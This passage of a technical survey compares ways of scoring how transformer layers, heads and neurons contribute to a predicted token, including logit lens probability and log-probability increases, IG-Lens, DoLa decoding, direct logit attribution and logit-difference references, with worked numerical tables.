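|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.17 points | 1.00 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 points | 0.98 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 points | 0.84 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 points | 0.38 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 points | 0.07 |

Scoring by the plain increase in probability gives a layer that acts when the target is at 50% more than 130 times the score of a layer that gives an identical push at 0.1%. The target usually has a very low probability in the early and middle layers, so the last layers get most of the plain increase because of their position. Scoring by the increase in log probability treats identical pushes almost equally until the target becomes fairly likely, and then gives them lower scores.

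Yu and Ananiadou checked this on Llama-7B without using the layers' own outputs. For each sentence, they took 61 evenly spaced points on the straight line from the embedding h_0 to the final vector and decoded the answer's probability at each. Every step along the line adds the same vector, so any difference between steps comes from the starting point. On average, the log probability rose roughly linearly over the first 40 steps, while the steady rise in probability came over the last 20.

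Part of the disagreement between "layers 23 to 31" and "layers 17 to 31" comes from using different units, probability and log probability. The increase in probability is useful for finding where the answer became likely, and the increase in log probability is better for finding where support for it began to build.

Scoring by log-probability has its own weakness, because the score can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 4.6, the same as a rise from 1% to 100%. Logit lens readings from early layers are often close to noise, so a large log-probability increase there may be a change between two meaningless small numbers.

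### Adding up the scores

Both kinds of increase, when added up across all layers, equal the total change between the embedding and the output, because each layer starts at the previous layer's final value and the intermediate values cancel. The same is true of sublayers taken in order. It isn't true of neurons, because they all start from the same vector and so don't form a sequence.

Yu and Ananiadou wanted a score that is at least approximately additive, and in Llama-7B the neuron scores only roughly add up to the sublayer scores. On questions about languages, the MLP sublayers' own log-probability increases add up to 1.74, while the scores of all the MLP neurons add up to 2.5. On questions about months, the totals are 3.05 and 2.8. The neuron total for the language questions is also small compared with the positive and negative scores that make it up. The positive scores add up to 77.4,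 so the negative ones must add up to about −75. The top 100 neurons alone add up to 6.4, more than twice the total for all neurons. It therefore makes little sense to say that a neuron supplies a certain percentage of its layer's contribution.

This matters for later work that uses the score. *Back Attention* (2025) uses the neuron formula to trace how models answer multi-step questions. *ACE* (2025), a method for editing the facts stored in a model, scores a layer by summing its neurons' increases, which can give a different figure from scoring the layer directly. *NEAT* (2025) uses "log-probability increase" to mean the fall in the log probability of the model's top token after a researcher removes a neuron. That is a total effect, so two papers can report "log-probability increases" that aren't comparable.

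### IG-Lens and the exact sum

The plain increase also reappears in a more elaborate form in *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026), which aims to divide a token's final probability among the layers so that the shares add up exactly. It builds on integrated gradients, a general technique for explaining a model's output. This technique moves from a baseline input to the real one in small steps, multiplies the output's gradient at each step by the size of the step, and adds up the results.

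Nguyen applies this to a path through the residual stream at one position. The path starts at a baseline vector, the average over all positions in the text, and runs in straight lines through the vectors after a chosen set of layers, ending at the final layer. The output is p_t(h), the logit lens probability of the target. If d is the difference between the vectors at two neighbouring chosen layers, j−1 and j, the share of layer j is

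share_j = ∫ ∇p_t(h_(j−1) + s·d) · d ds, with s running from 0 to 1

The integral of a function's slope along a line is the change in the function from one end to the other. Each share is therefore

share_j = p_t(h_j) − p_t(h_(j−1))

and in the sum every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

[p_t(h_1) − p_t(h_base)] + [p_t(h_2) − p_t(h_1)] + … + [p_t(h_L) − p_t(h_(L−1))] = p_t(h_L) − p_t(h_base)

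That completes the proof and also shows that a layer's share is the difference between two logit lens probabilities. If the researcher includes every layer, this share is the probability increase described at the start of this section, except that the first layer has a different baseline. The default version of the method adds up the observed changes in probability along each line without computing gradients, so one step would be enough. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it gave the same totals with 4 steps as with 64.

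Nguyen acknowledges that the telescoping step is elementary but argues that it is valuable because it decomposes probability exactly, whereas other additive methods decompose logits. But the exactness provides no new information about any layer, because the shares add up to the total change even when the intermediate probabilities are wrong. If the logit lens gives the wrong probability after layer 12, the shares of layers 12 and 13 are both wrong, but their sum is still right.

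IG-Lens scores only whole layers, but integration could also be useful for scoring the neurons within a layer. Replacing d in the formula with the sum of the neurons' outputs would give each neuron its own integral. These integrals would add up exactly to the layer's increase, which Yu and Ananiadou's neuron scores don't do.

In a worked example, Nguyen asks Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the capital of Vietnam and tracks each token of its answer, "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi". The readings below come from adding up the shares.

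| | Up to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share for "capital" | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 |
| Reading for "capital" | 0.959 | 0.992 | 0.911 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Share for "anoi" | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 |
| Reading for "anoi" | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.220 | 0.410 | 1.000 |

The model can be nearly certain of "capital" early, since the question contains the phrase, but more than half of the probability of "anoi" appears in the last layer. The table puts the onset of "capital" at layer 12, which means only that the token was readable by then. The example includes no earlier layer, so layer 12 gets credit for everything the layers below it contributed. Nguyen notes that the shares depend on which layers the researcher chooses.

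The entry of −0.081 means that the probability of "capital" was lower after layer 14 than before it. Layer 15 then restored almost the same amount. Nguyen counts such negative shares as an advantage over the logit lens, which "hides" them, but the readings in the second row show the same dip. We can't tell from either row whether layer 14 weakened the prediction or only left the vector in a form that the unembedding decodes less well.

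The paper proposes a test that could answer this kind of question. If the method places a token's onset at some layer, removing that layer should lower the token's probability more than removing a layer with a small share. Nguyen presents this only as a plan, and no results appear to have been published yet. A second planned comparison, between the method's onset and the layer where the logit lens probability crosses a threshold, would be less informative. Nguyen's preferred definition of onset is the earliest layer at which the running total of shares reaches a given fraction and stays there. Apart from the baseline, that running total is the logit lens probability, so the test would only compare two ways of setting a threshold.

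### Does a late rise mark the correct token?

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed in *DoLa* to use log-probability increases to generate text, choosing each token by how much its probability rises between an early layer and the last one. They expected factual knowledge to enter the prediction in the upper layers. In their example, the correct answer is "Olympia", the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a high probability throughout the model because it is a plausible kind of word, while the probability of "Olympia" rises in the higher layers.

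DoLa decodes the stream at an early layer M as well as at the final layer N, and gives each candidate token i the score

score_i = log p_i(h_N) − log p_i(h_M)

Each token's score is the increase in its log-probability from layer M to layer N. A softmax over these scores gives the new distribution. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 40% at both layers, and "Olympia" rises from 5% to 30%. "Seattle" scores 0 and "Olympia" scores log 6, or about 1.79. If these are the only candidates, "Olympia" gets 86% in the new distribution, even though "Seattle" is more likely in the model's original output.

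Without a safeguard, the method would often pick absurd tokens, because a token whose probability rose from one in ten million to one in ten thousand would score 6.9, well above "Olympia". DoLa therefore considers only tokens whose final probability is at least a tenth of the top token's. For each token it generates, it searches a permitted range of layers and picks the early layer whose distribution differs most from the final one. It measures this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.

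DoLa's results looked strong on the first generation of Llama models. Chuang and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One multiple-choice version measures the share of probability that a model puts on the true answers, and DoLa raised this from 40.6% to 63.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. DoLa also raised the share of questions on which that model ranked the best answer first, from 25.6% to 32.2%, but slightly lowered that share for the 33-billion-parameter model. Choosing the early layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding.

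Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried DoLa on ten models from seven families and found a problem in the original scoring. Chuang and colleagues had summed the raw token scores for each answer as if they were log probabilities, without applying the final softmax. Such sums can favour long or short answers, depending on the sign of the scores. After Da Silva and colleagues corrected this, the first Llama 7B model still improved on the probability-share measure, but to 52% instead of 64%.

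Most other models gained nothing, even with the best settings for each. The table shows how often the model ranked the best TruthfulQA answer first and the share of probability it assigned to true answers.

| Model | Best answer first, ordinary → DoLa | Share on true answers, ordinary → DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% → 32% | 41% → 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 37% → 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 49% → 49% |
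| Mistral 7B | 32% → 32% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 58% → 51% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 63% → 46% |

On FACTOR, which tests whether a model picks the factually correct continuation of a news text, Llama 1 gained five points, Pythia lost three, and no other model's score changed by more than one. Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the answers through the layers and found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers started low, then began to spike at the same layer. If both rise together, subtracting an early layer's reading does little to tell them apart. The researchers could not establish why models differ. OLMo, the only model with suitable checkpoints, already had late spikes early in its training, which counts against the guess that a second stage of pretraining causes them.

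Some scores may not have moved at all because the early readings were almost uniform. *PruneCD* (2025) found that DoLa's early-layer distributions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75, against 1.37 for the final output. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread, and a uniform distribution over this model's 128,256 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76 in natural-logarithm units. In the paper's example, the early layer's top 25 tokens included none of the final top 25. If an early reading gives every token nearly the same probability, DoLa subtracts nearly the same amount from every score. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the softmax's output, so the result is almost the original distribution.

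In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) report that DoLa improved TruthfulQA scores for four Llama 1 models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. On Mistral-7B the share of probability on true answers rose from 48.0% to 56.3%, whereas Da Silva and colleagues had found no change. The most likely reason for the difference is that Sakai and colleagues followed the original DoLa evaluation, which Da Silva and colleagues had criticised. On FACTOR, Mistral-7B gained four points on Wikipedia texts and none on news, while Llama 65B lost almost two points on Wikipedia texts.

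In their data, the choice of the early layer looks less refined than in the original description. On TruthfulQA with Llama-7B, DoLa selected layer 16, the lowest layer available to it, more than 80% of the time. For this model, the score was usually the increase in the target token's probability over the upper half of the stack.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied late rises in token probability when the model was confidently wrong. They took 500 wrong and 500 correct answers from an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, all with an average token probability of at least 95%, and used the logit lens to measure the gap between the top two logits at each layer. In both groups the gap stayed near zero through layer 26 of 32, then grew past 4 within about three layers. On average, the final top token ranked first from layer 28.4 onward for wrong answers and from layer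 27.3 onward for correct ones.

They also tested whether the size of the late growth could identify errors. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is chance. The late growth scored 0.62 on Mistral-7B and 0.59 on Qwen3-8B. The entropy of the final output, which needs no intermediate layers, did better, with 0.69 and 0.73.

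DoLa removed only 8.3% of the confident errors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct while keeping 97.1% of the correct answers. This is partly because DoLa excludes any token whose final probability is below a cut-off, originally one tenth of the top token's. When the top token has a probability above about 91%, all the other tokens together fall below the cut-off, so DoLa has to choose the top token, however little its probability rose. Huang and colleagues also tried 24 variants that contrasted different layers at different strengths, on 200 errors and 200 correct answers each from Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. Among the variants that kept at least 97% of the correct answers, the best corrected only two to four more answers than it made wrong.

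Huang and colleagues selected answers that ended up with high confidence, so the probability was almost certain to rise steeply at some layer in both groups. Their comparison therefore shows that a late rise is not a sign of truth among confident answers, but it doesn't cover uncertain answers, where DoLa has more room to change the choice. The corrected scores on ten models are better evidence for uncertain answers, and they show a clear benefit only for Llama 1 and, on TruthfulQA, Pythia.

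## Dividing the final logits among the layers

Direct logit attribution splits the target token's final logit into one term per layer, which is possible because the final vector is a sum of what the layers added. Unlike measuring a rise in probability between two lens readings, it doesn't require applying the unembedding inside the stack, where the model itself never applies it.

### The additive split

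The final logit is z_t = Norm(h_L) · u_t. In a model with RMSNorm, let s be the root mean square of h_L. The normalisation's learned multipliers are the same on every prompt, so a researcher can merge them into the unembedding. With w_t for the target's column after this step,

z_t = h_L · w_t / s

Replacing h_L with the embedding plus all the layers' outputs gives

z_t = h_0 · w_t / s + (a_1 + m_1) · w_t / s + … + (a_L + m_L) · w_t / s

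Layer l's share of the logit is (a_l + m_l) · w_t / s. This formula needs two small changes for LayerNorm, which also subtracts a mean and adds a learned bias. A researcher can subtract each term's own mean separately, and the bias contributes a constant that belongs to no layer.

The same algebra splits a layer's share among its attention heads and neurons, because the layer's output is the sum of their outputs. Unlike the neuron scores of Yu and Ananiadou, these smaller shares add up exactly to the layer's share.

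Ferrando and colleagues also divide the logit among the words of the prompt. An attention sublayer's output is a sum over positions, so each position has its own share of the logit. But by the middle layers, the vector at a position mixes several input tokens, so they estimate the mixture and divide the position's share accordingly. In their illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its share is 5 + 1 = 6. On tests of English grammar, the words with the largest shares were a closer match to the words that determine the correct form than those found by gradients or by deleting words. Estimating the mixture helped most when the deciding word was far from the prediction.

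### What a frozen normalisation hides

The shares add up because every term has the same divisor s. But s depends on h_L, so every layer influences it. The formula ignores this and holds s at the value it had on the run in question, which researchers call freezing the normalisation. A layer's true direct effect is the change in the logit when a researcher takes the layer's output out of the final sum and recomputes s:

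direct effect = Norm(h_L) · u_t − Norm(h_L − a_l − m_l) · u_t

A layer's share of a logit can differ greatly from how much that logit changes when the layer's output is removed. Suppose a layer's output is exactly one fifth of the final vector h_L. With the normalisation scale s frozen, the layer gets a fifth of every logit. But subtracting its output from h_L only shortens the vector, and normalisation restores the length, so no logit changes.

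*READ* (2026), a paper on models that classify video, found that between 32% and 44% of the direction that reads out the logit lay along the stream itself, where a block gets credit merely for changing the stream's length. To correct this, the paper lets the divisor vary as the stream moves from its value before a block to its value after it, and averages the gradient along that path. For a whole layer, this integral equals the change in the logit-lens logit, just as Nguyen's integral reduced to a change in probability. The method therefore avoids freezing the normalisation, but it again depends on intermediate readings.

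Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared frozen shares with direct effects on the correct next token's logit for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The team then fine-tuned the model while replacing each normalisation with division by a fixed number. The difference fell to zero, because the two measures are mathematically equal when the divisor is fixed.

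Part of the 49% error may be harmless. A change in s multiplies every logit by the same factor. If the raw logits are all large and have the same sign, most of the resulting change is common to all tokens and does not affect the softmax output. Baroni and colleagues looked at one token's logit at a time, so their figure would include any such common change.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, separated the divisor's part for a difference between two logits, in which common changes cancel. If deleting a sentence from the prompt changes the final vector from h to h′ and the divisor from s to s′, the normalised vector changes by

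h/s − h′/s′ = (h − h′)/s + h′(s′ − s)/(s·s′)

A frozen normalisation keeps only (h − h′)/s. On yes-or-no questions, the remaining term had little effect on the logit difference in the two open models presented as representative. This is reassuring for logit differences, but deleting a sentence differs from removing a layer. A whole layer usually adds a longer vector than one head does, so it can also change s more.

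Some researchers freeze the normalisation on purpose. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), which studies how GPT-2 XL responds to losing attention heads, uses the undamaged run's divisor for both the undamaged and damaged runs. Any change in a component's share then comes from the component's own output, but the shares leave out the effect of changes in the divisor. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* confirmed by experiment that a change in the divisor alone can restore part of the logit lost when a head is removed.

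### A share needs a reference

Because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, a layer's raw share means little until a researcher compares the target with something. Suppose three layers produce the final logits of the earlier Colosseum example, and the embedding contributes nothing:

| | Added to Rome, Paris, Milan, Oslo | Raw share of "Rome" | Share minus the vocabulary average | "Rome" minus "Paris" | "Rome" minus "Milan" |
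|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Layer 3 | 0, −1, 0, −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

The raw share ranks layer 1 first, although that layer doesn't change the probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda call the raw logit a somewhat unprincipled metric for this reason, but note that it tends to work in practice.

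Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary from each logit gives centred logits. In the formula, w_t becomes w_t − w̄, where w̄ is the average column. TransformerLens, an interpretability software library, does this by default. Centring doesn't require choosing a rival token, but the average gives every token equal weight, including thousands that are very improbable. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a layer that only lowers 40,000 very improbable tokens by one logit each adds 0.8 to the target's centred logit, yet hardly changes the probability of any likely token.

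To divide the logit difference among the layers, we replace w_t with w_t − w_r, the target token's column minus a competing token's. Each layer's share is then its contribution to the difference between the target's logit and the competing token's, and the shares add up to the final logit difference.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses both references. It calculates the shares from centred logits. For experiments that remove components, it measures the target's lead over the strongest rival token, because removal shrinks the final vector and with it the divisor, which inflates all the logits together. In models trained by others, the fall in the raw logit and the fall in the lead disagreed up to 45% of the time. However, the strongest rival may change after a removal, and shares add up only if the rival stays the same throughout.

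### The case for logit difference over probability

Heimersheim and Nanda's main argument is that the logit difference fits the way a transformer computes. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the same vector always adds the same amount to the logit difference, apart from the effect of normalisation. If a head always lowers the logits of repeated names by one, it scores 1 wherever it acts. Its effect on the probability depends on the starting point, as in the earlier table of equal logit increases.

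Their example from GPT-2 medium also shows log probability flattening as the target becomes likely. They patched the model layer by layer on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The answer's log probability levelled off after layer 17, and a modest increase in the logit difference around that layer corresponded to a jump in probability.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) showed that the choice can change a conclusion about factual recall. Activation patching measures total effects by copying part of one run into another. Zhang and Nanda took 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They ran GPT-2 XL on the second prompt, replaced the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at one position with those from the first prompt's run, and measured how far the first prompt's answer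 recovered. They did this across layers and positions, and also ran a version that corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings.

Earlier researchers proposed that the model looks up a fact at the last token of the subject. The table gives the total effect at that token divided by the total effect at the middle tokens of the subject.

| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
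|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced and the effect is measured in probability, the last token appears more than four times as important as the middle tokens. In logit difference, its lead is small, and the middle tokens appear more important when noise is used instead of replacement. The result depends heavily on the unit, but the experiment can't show which unit is right because there was no independent evidence of where GPT-2 XL looks up facts.

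Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the target. Zhang and Nanda used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". After they swapped names, the right answer's average probability was only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, here a fall of at least 0.027. One head known to hurt performance lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it. With three unrelated names in the sentence, the right answer's probability fell to 0.0005. They then missed both known harmful heads using probability, but could still detect them using logit difference.

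Zhang and Nanda also want to exclude heads that raise the logits of all names equally, since these don't affect the choice between "Mary" and "John". Measuring the logit difference between the two names excludes these heads, just as the difference between "has" and "have" isolates grammatical agreement.

### What the logit difference leaves out

It is a mistake to exclude contributions that raise both tokens' logits when measuring how much each layer contributed to the whole prediction. In the Colosseum table, layer 2 gets no credit when "Rome" is compared with "Paris", but it raises the probability of "Rome" from 25% to 44% if the layers act in the order shown.

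Each layer's share also depends heavily on the rival. Against "Milan", layer 2 gets the whole lead and layer 3 gets nothing. In practice, the choice of rival can also determine which aspect of a word the score measures. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares "bug" with "insect" on the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". In Qwen3.5-2B, "bug" leads by 20.37 logits.

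He and colleagues break down the lead by expressing every column of the unembedding as a combination of a few learned directions, each shared by related tokens. These directions contribute 20.43 in total, leaving −0.06 unexplained, and the largest contributions come from directions related to software defects. If the rival were "complaint", which also fits the verb "filed", other directions would probably dominate. Their method divides the lead by subject matter rather than by layer. But both kinds of division are linear once the normalisation is frozen, so combining them could show which layers add to the lead of "bug" through its software sense.

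A logit difference can also rise because the competing token's logit has fallen. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this for patching, where the corrupted run often gives a wrong answer a high probability. Any damage that pushes the model's output towards a uniform distribution then makes that answer less likely and raises the logit difference. They advise checking each token's logit or log probability separately.

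Oskin divided the final logits among the components for a hundred pairs of positions in each of several models. The positions in a pair shared their last four tokens but had different confident predictions, so each position had a winning token and a plausible losing one. In at least 95% of pairs, the components together still raised the losing token's logit, but they raised the winning token's logit by more, with a median gap of three to five logits. In these cases, there was little sign of components specifically suppressing the losing token.

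Components that lower wrong answers do exist, and a score based on the target's logit alone misses them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces the target's logit back through the model, acknowledges this limitation. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, designed a measure to catch such components. They gave small models multiple-choice questions with an instruction to answer as, for example, a good student or a bad student. They selected questions that the model got right with one persona and wrong with the other, copied parts of the successful run into the failed one, and computed

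relative difference = change in the correct option's logit − change in the average logit of A, B, C and D

If a component leaves the correct option's logit unchanged and lowers each wrong option's logit by 1, the average falls by 0.75, so the component scores 0.75. Poonia and Jain contrast this with a "simple logit difference", their term for the change in the correct option's own logit, which would be zero here.

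Their measure is closer to the usual logit difference than the wording implies, because it equals three quarters of the average change in the correct option's lead over the three wrong ones. Averaging prevents any single wrong option from determining the result. Like the usual logit difference, the measure gives a score of zero to a component that raises all four letters equally above the rest of the vocabulary.

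None of these references suits every question. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, but they recommend computing several metrics because doing so adds little work. Reporting the target's log probability alongside its logit difference from a rival token would show when a layer raises both tokens' logits together.

### Effects that pass through later layers

Even with the right reference and an unfrozen normalisation, a direct share leaves out everything a layer does by changing the input to later layers. Poonia and Jain found that patching the early MLP layers of Llama 3.2 1B had some of the largest total effects on the answer, but when they restricted each MLP layer to its direct effect on the output, only the layers near the end had any effect. Direct attribution would have assigned almost nothing to the layers where the persona first made a difference.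 So Nguyen is mistaken to recommend direct logit attribution to readers who want a layer's total effect.

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for attention heads that find an answer in a long text when the answer requires some inference, such as naming "Yuki" after reading a sentence that connects her with the Eiffel Tower. Their score multiplies what a head adds by the answer token's column of the unembedding, then compares the contribution from the relevant sentence with that from the rest of the text.

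Apart from the normalisation, a head's direct share of the logits leaves out two effects of later layers. A later attention head can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, and a later MLP can turn a vector unrelated to the answer into one that favours it. Late heads have fewer layers after them to redirect their output, so their direct shares tend to be larger whether or not they retrieve the answer.

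As a partial correction, Gema and colleagues borrow the matrix A_l from the tuned lens. If o is a head's output, the corrected score is

u_t · (A_l o)

instead of u_t · o. The matrix can stand in for the part of the later computation that behaves linearly, but not for what the MLPs do nonlinearly.

The correction gave mixed results on Gemma-3-27B. Most of the high-scoring heads were still between layers 35 and 60, but they now included two heads in layer 11 that the uncorrected score had ranked low. The team disabled sets of top-scoring heads and measured how well the model still answered. The uncorrected score picked the more damaging heads when the sets were small, but the corrected score did better on large sets and came close to a simpler score based only on where heads attend. The uncorrected score's weakness on large sets in this model therefore doesn't come entirely from ignoring later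 layers.

Patching single heads also gave a different ranking. Only two of the top ten heads by direct share were among the top ten by patching on Qwen3-8B, and only three were on Gemma-3-12B. But disabling the top 50 heads by direct share in Qwen3-8B reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to zero, while disabling the top 50 chosen by the best competing method reduced it only to 0.292. Direct shares can therefore identify an important group of components even when they don't rank its members reliably.

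### When a later layer erases what an earlier one wrote

A direct share also assumes that what a layer writes is still in the stream at the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head for which this is false. The model, GELU-4L, has four layers with eight attention heads each. The head, L0H2, is in the first layer. To track its output b through the stream, they used the projection ratio

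ratio = (h · b) / (b · b)

which is 1 if the stream h contains all of b and 0 if it contains nothing in that direction. The ratio was close to 1 from the time the head wrote its output until the third layer's attention, where it fell close to zero. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output. To check that they were responding to L0H2, the team hid its output from the values those heads read. The ratio then stayed at 0.91 after the third layer's attention, compared with 0.12 normally.

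Direct logit attribution gives L0H2 a share as if its output had not been erased, and gives the erasing heads a roughly opposite share. Across many positions, L0H2's contribution to the logit gap between the model's top two tokens had a correlation of −0.70 with that of the erasing heads. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. The shares still add up correctly, but L0H2's share alone includes an effect that is largely erased before the output.

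The team then built prompts to exploit this. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly gives "bottom" a higher logit than "top", and L0H2 accounts for a large share of the lead. That share stayed about the same when they replaced the head's input with each of 300 random, unrelated texts. The head was pushing towards "bottom" regardless of the prompt, so it can't have been using the prompt to determine the answer. The shares of the other heads that had contributed heavily changed a lot under the same replacement.

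This is one head in a small model, and Janiak and colleagues don't claim it is typical. They recommend adding patching experiments and testing prompts with different correct answers, since a constant push of this kind tends to average out across such prompts.

Cancellation is common in larger models too, though it needn't come from erasure. Oskin split the predictions of a 12-layer model among 46,080 neurons and attention channels. The negative contributions added up to about twenty times the net total. The 53 components with the largest shares were enough to reach 90% of the net total, but it took 23,971 components to reach 90% of the total when signs were ignored. Oskin treats the 53 as the explanation and most of the rest as maintaining the residual stream.

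Percentages for layers have the same problem. If three layers contribute 8, −7 and 2 to a logit of 3, the first layer's contribution is 267% of the net total, or 47% of the sum of the absolute values. Both percentages are hard to interpret without the other two contributions.

Removal experiments partly support Oskin's choice. Removing a median of 13 of the highest-ranked components changed the prediction, while removing the same number of random ones rarely did. But the target's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of the removed components' shares, because removing those components changed the outputs of the rest.

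## What each score gives a layer that only reorders the candidates

A reordering layer changes the ranking of the candidate tokens without making the target token more probable. Some scores are high for such a layer, while others are zero or negative. The scores differ because the target's probability depends on all the other logits.

### The change in log probability

Let p_j be token j's probability before a layer, z_j its logit, and d_j the amount by which the layer changes that logit. The target's new probability is

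p_t′ = exp(z_t + d_t) / (sum over j of exp(z_j + d_j))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the old softmax denominator turns every exp(z_j) into p_j:

p_t′ = p_t × exp(d_t) / (sum over j of p_j × exp(d_j))

Taking logarithms then gives the log-probability increase:

log p_t′ − log p_t = d_t − log(sum over j of p_j × exp(d_j))

This is exact for logit lens readings if d_j is the whole difference between the two readings, including any effect of the normalisation divisor. The last term is the change in the log of the softmax denominator. It weights each token by its probability before the layer, so an improbable token has little effect unless the layer raises its logit by a lot.

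The score is zero when exp(d_t) equals the probability-weighted average of exp(d_j) over all tokens. The target is part of that average, but taking it out leaves an equivalent condition on the others:

exp(d_t) = sum over j ≠ t of [p_j / (1 − p_t)] × exp(d_j)

The plain probability increase is zero in exactly the same cases. Both scores compare the target's probability with the combined probability of all the other tokens, so neither depends on how that combined probability is divided among them. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the probabilities can vary in V − 1 independent ways, and fixing the target's probability removes only one of these.

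Overtaking a rival r depends on just two tokens. A target that starts behind the rival ends up ahead if

d_t − d_r > log(p_r / p_t)

A layer can meet both this condition and the zero condition. If the target already has more than half of the probability, it is already first, so the layer can't lift it to first place this way.

For small changes there is a simpler version. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on training, gives the rate at which log p_t changes with each logit: the derivative in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) is 1 − p_t for the target's own logit and −p_j for any other. The log-probability increase is therefore roughly d_t minus the probability-weighted average of all the d_j. For larger changes this estimate is too high, and the excess is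 exactly a KL divergence:

log-probability increase = d_t − (sum over j of p_j × d_j) − D(before ‖ after)

A layer that changes the distribution a lot must therefore raise the target's logit by much more than the average logit change just to keep the target's probability the same.

### Four layers and one starting distribution

The numbers below are invented for illustration. The vocabulary has four tokens: the target, a rival that starts with a higher probability, and two others, X and Y. Layers A to D are alternatives that each act on the same starting distribution.

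| | Target | Rival | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| After layer A | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| After layer B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After layer C | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After layer D | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The target overtakes the rival only if its logit gains more than log(0.40/0.30), or about 0.29, on the rival's. The next table gives each layer's scores, using natural logarithms throughout.

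| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability increase | 0.16 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Log-probability increase | 0.43 | 0 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Change in logit difference, target minus rival | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Change in the target's centred logit | 0.52 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Target's rank | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| KL divergence, D(before ‖ after) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

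Layer A is an ordinary helpful layer, and all its scores are favourable. Layer B halves the rival's probability and splits the difference equally between X and Y. Its logit changes are 0 for the target, −0.69 for the rival and 0.51 for each of the others. The sum in the formula is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, whose logarithm is 0, so both increases are zero even though the target is now the most probable candidate.

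The logit difference gives A and B nearly the same score because both roughly double the ratio of the target's probability to the rival's, from 0.75 to about 1.5. In A, the target's probability rises and those of all three other tokens fall, while in B the ratio rises only because the rival's probability falls.

Layer B's centred logit change is negative even though the layer puts the target in first place. Centring subtracts the unweighted average of the four logit changes, which is positive because two tokens' logits rose and only one fell. Weighting each change by the token's starting probability would make the average −0.12, because the rival started with more probability than X and Y together.

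Layer C lowers the target's probability but lowers the rival's by four times as much, which moves the target into first place. Both increases score this as harmful, while the logit difference scores it as helpful.

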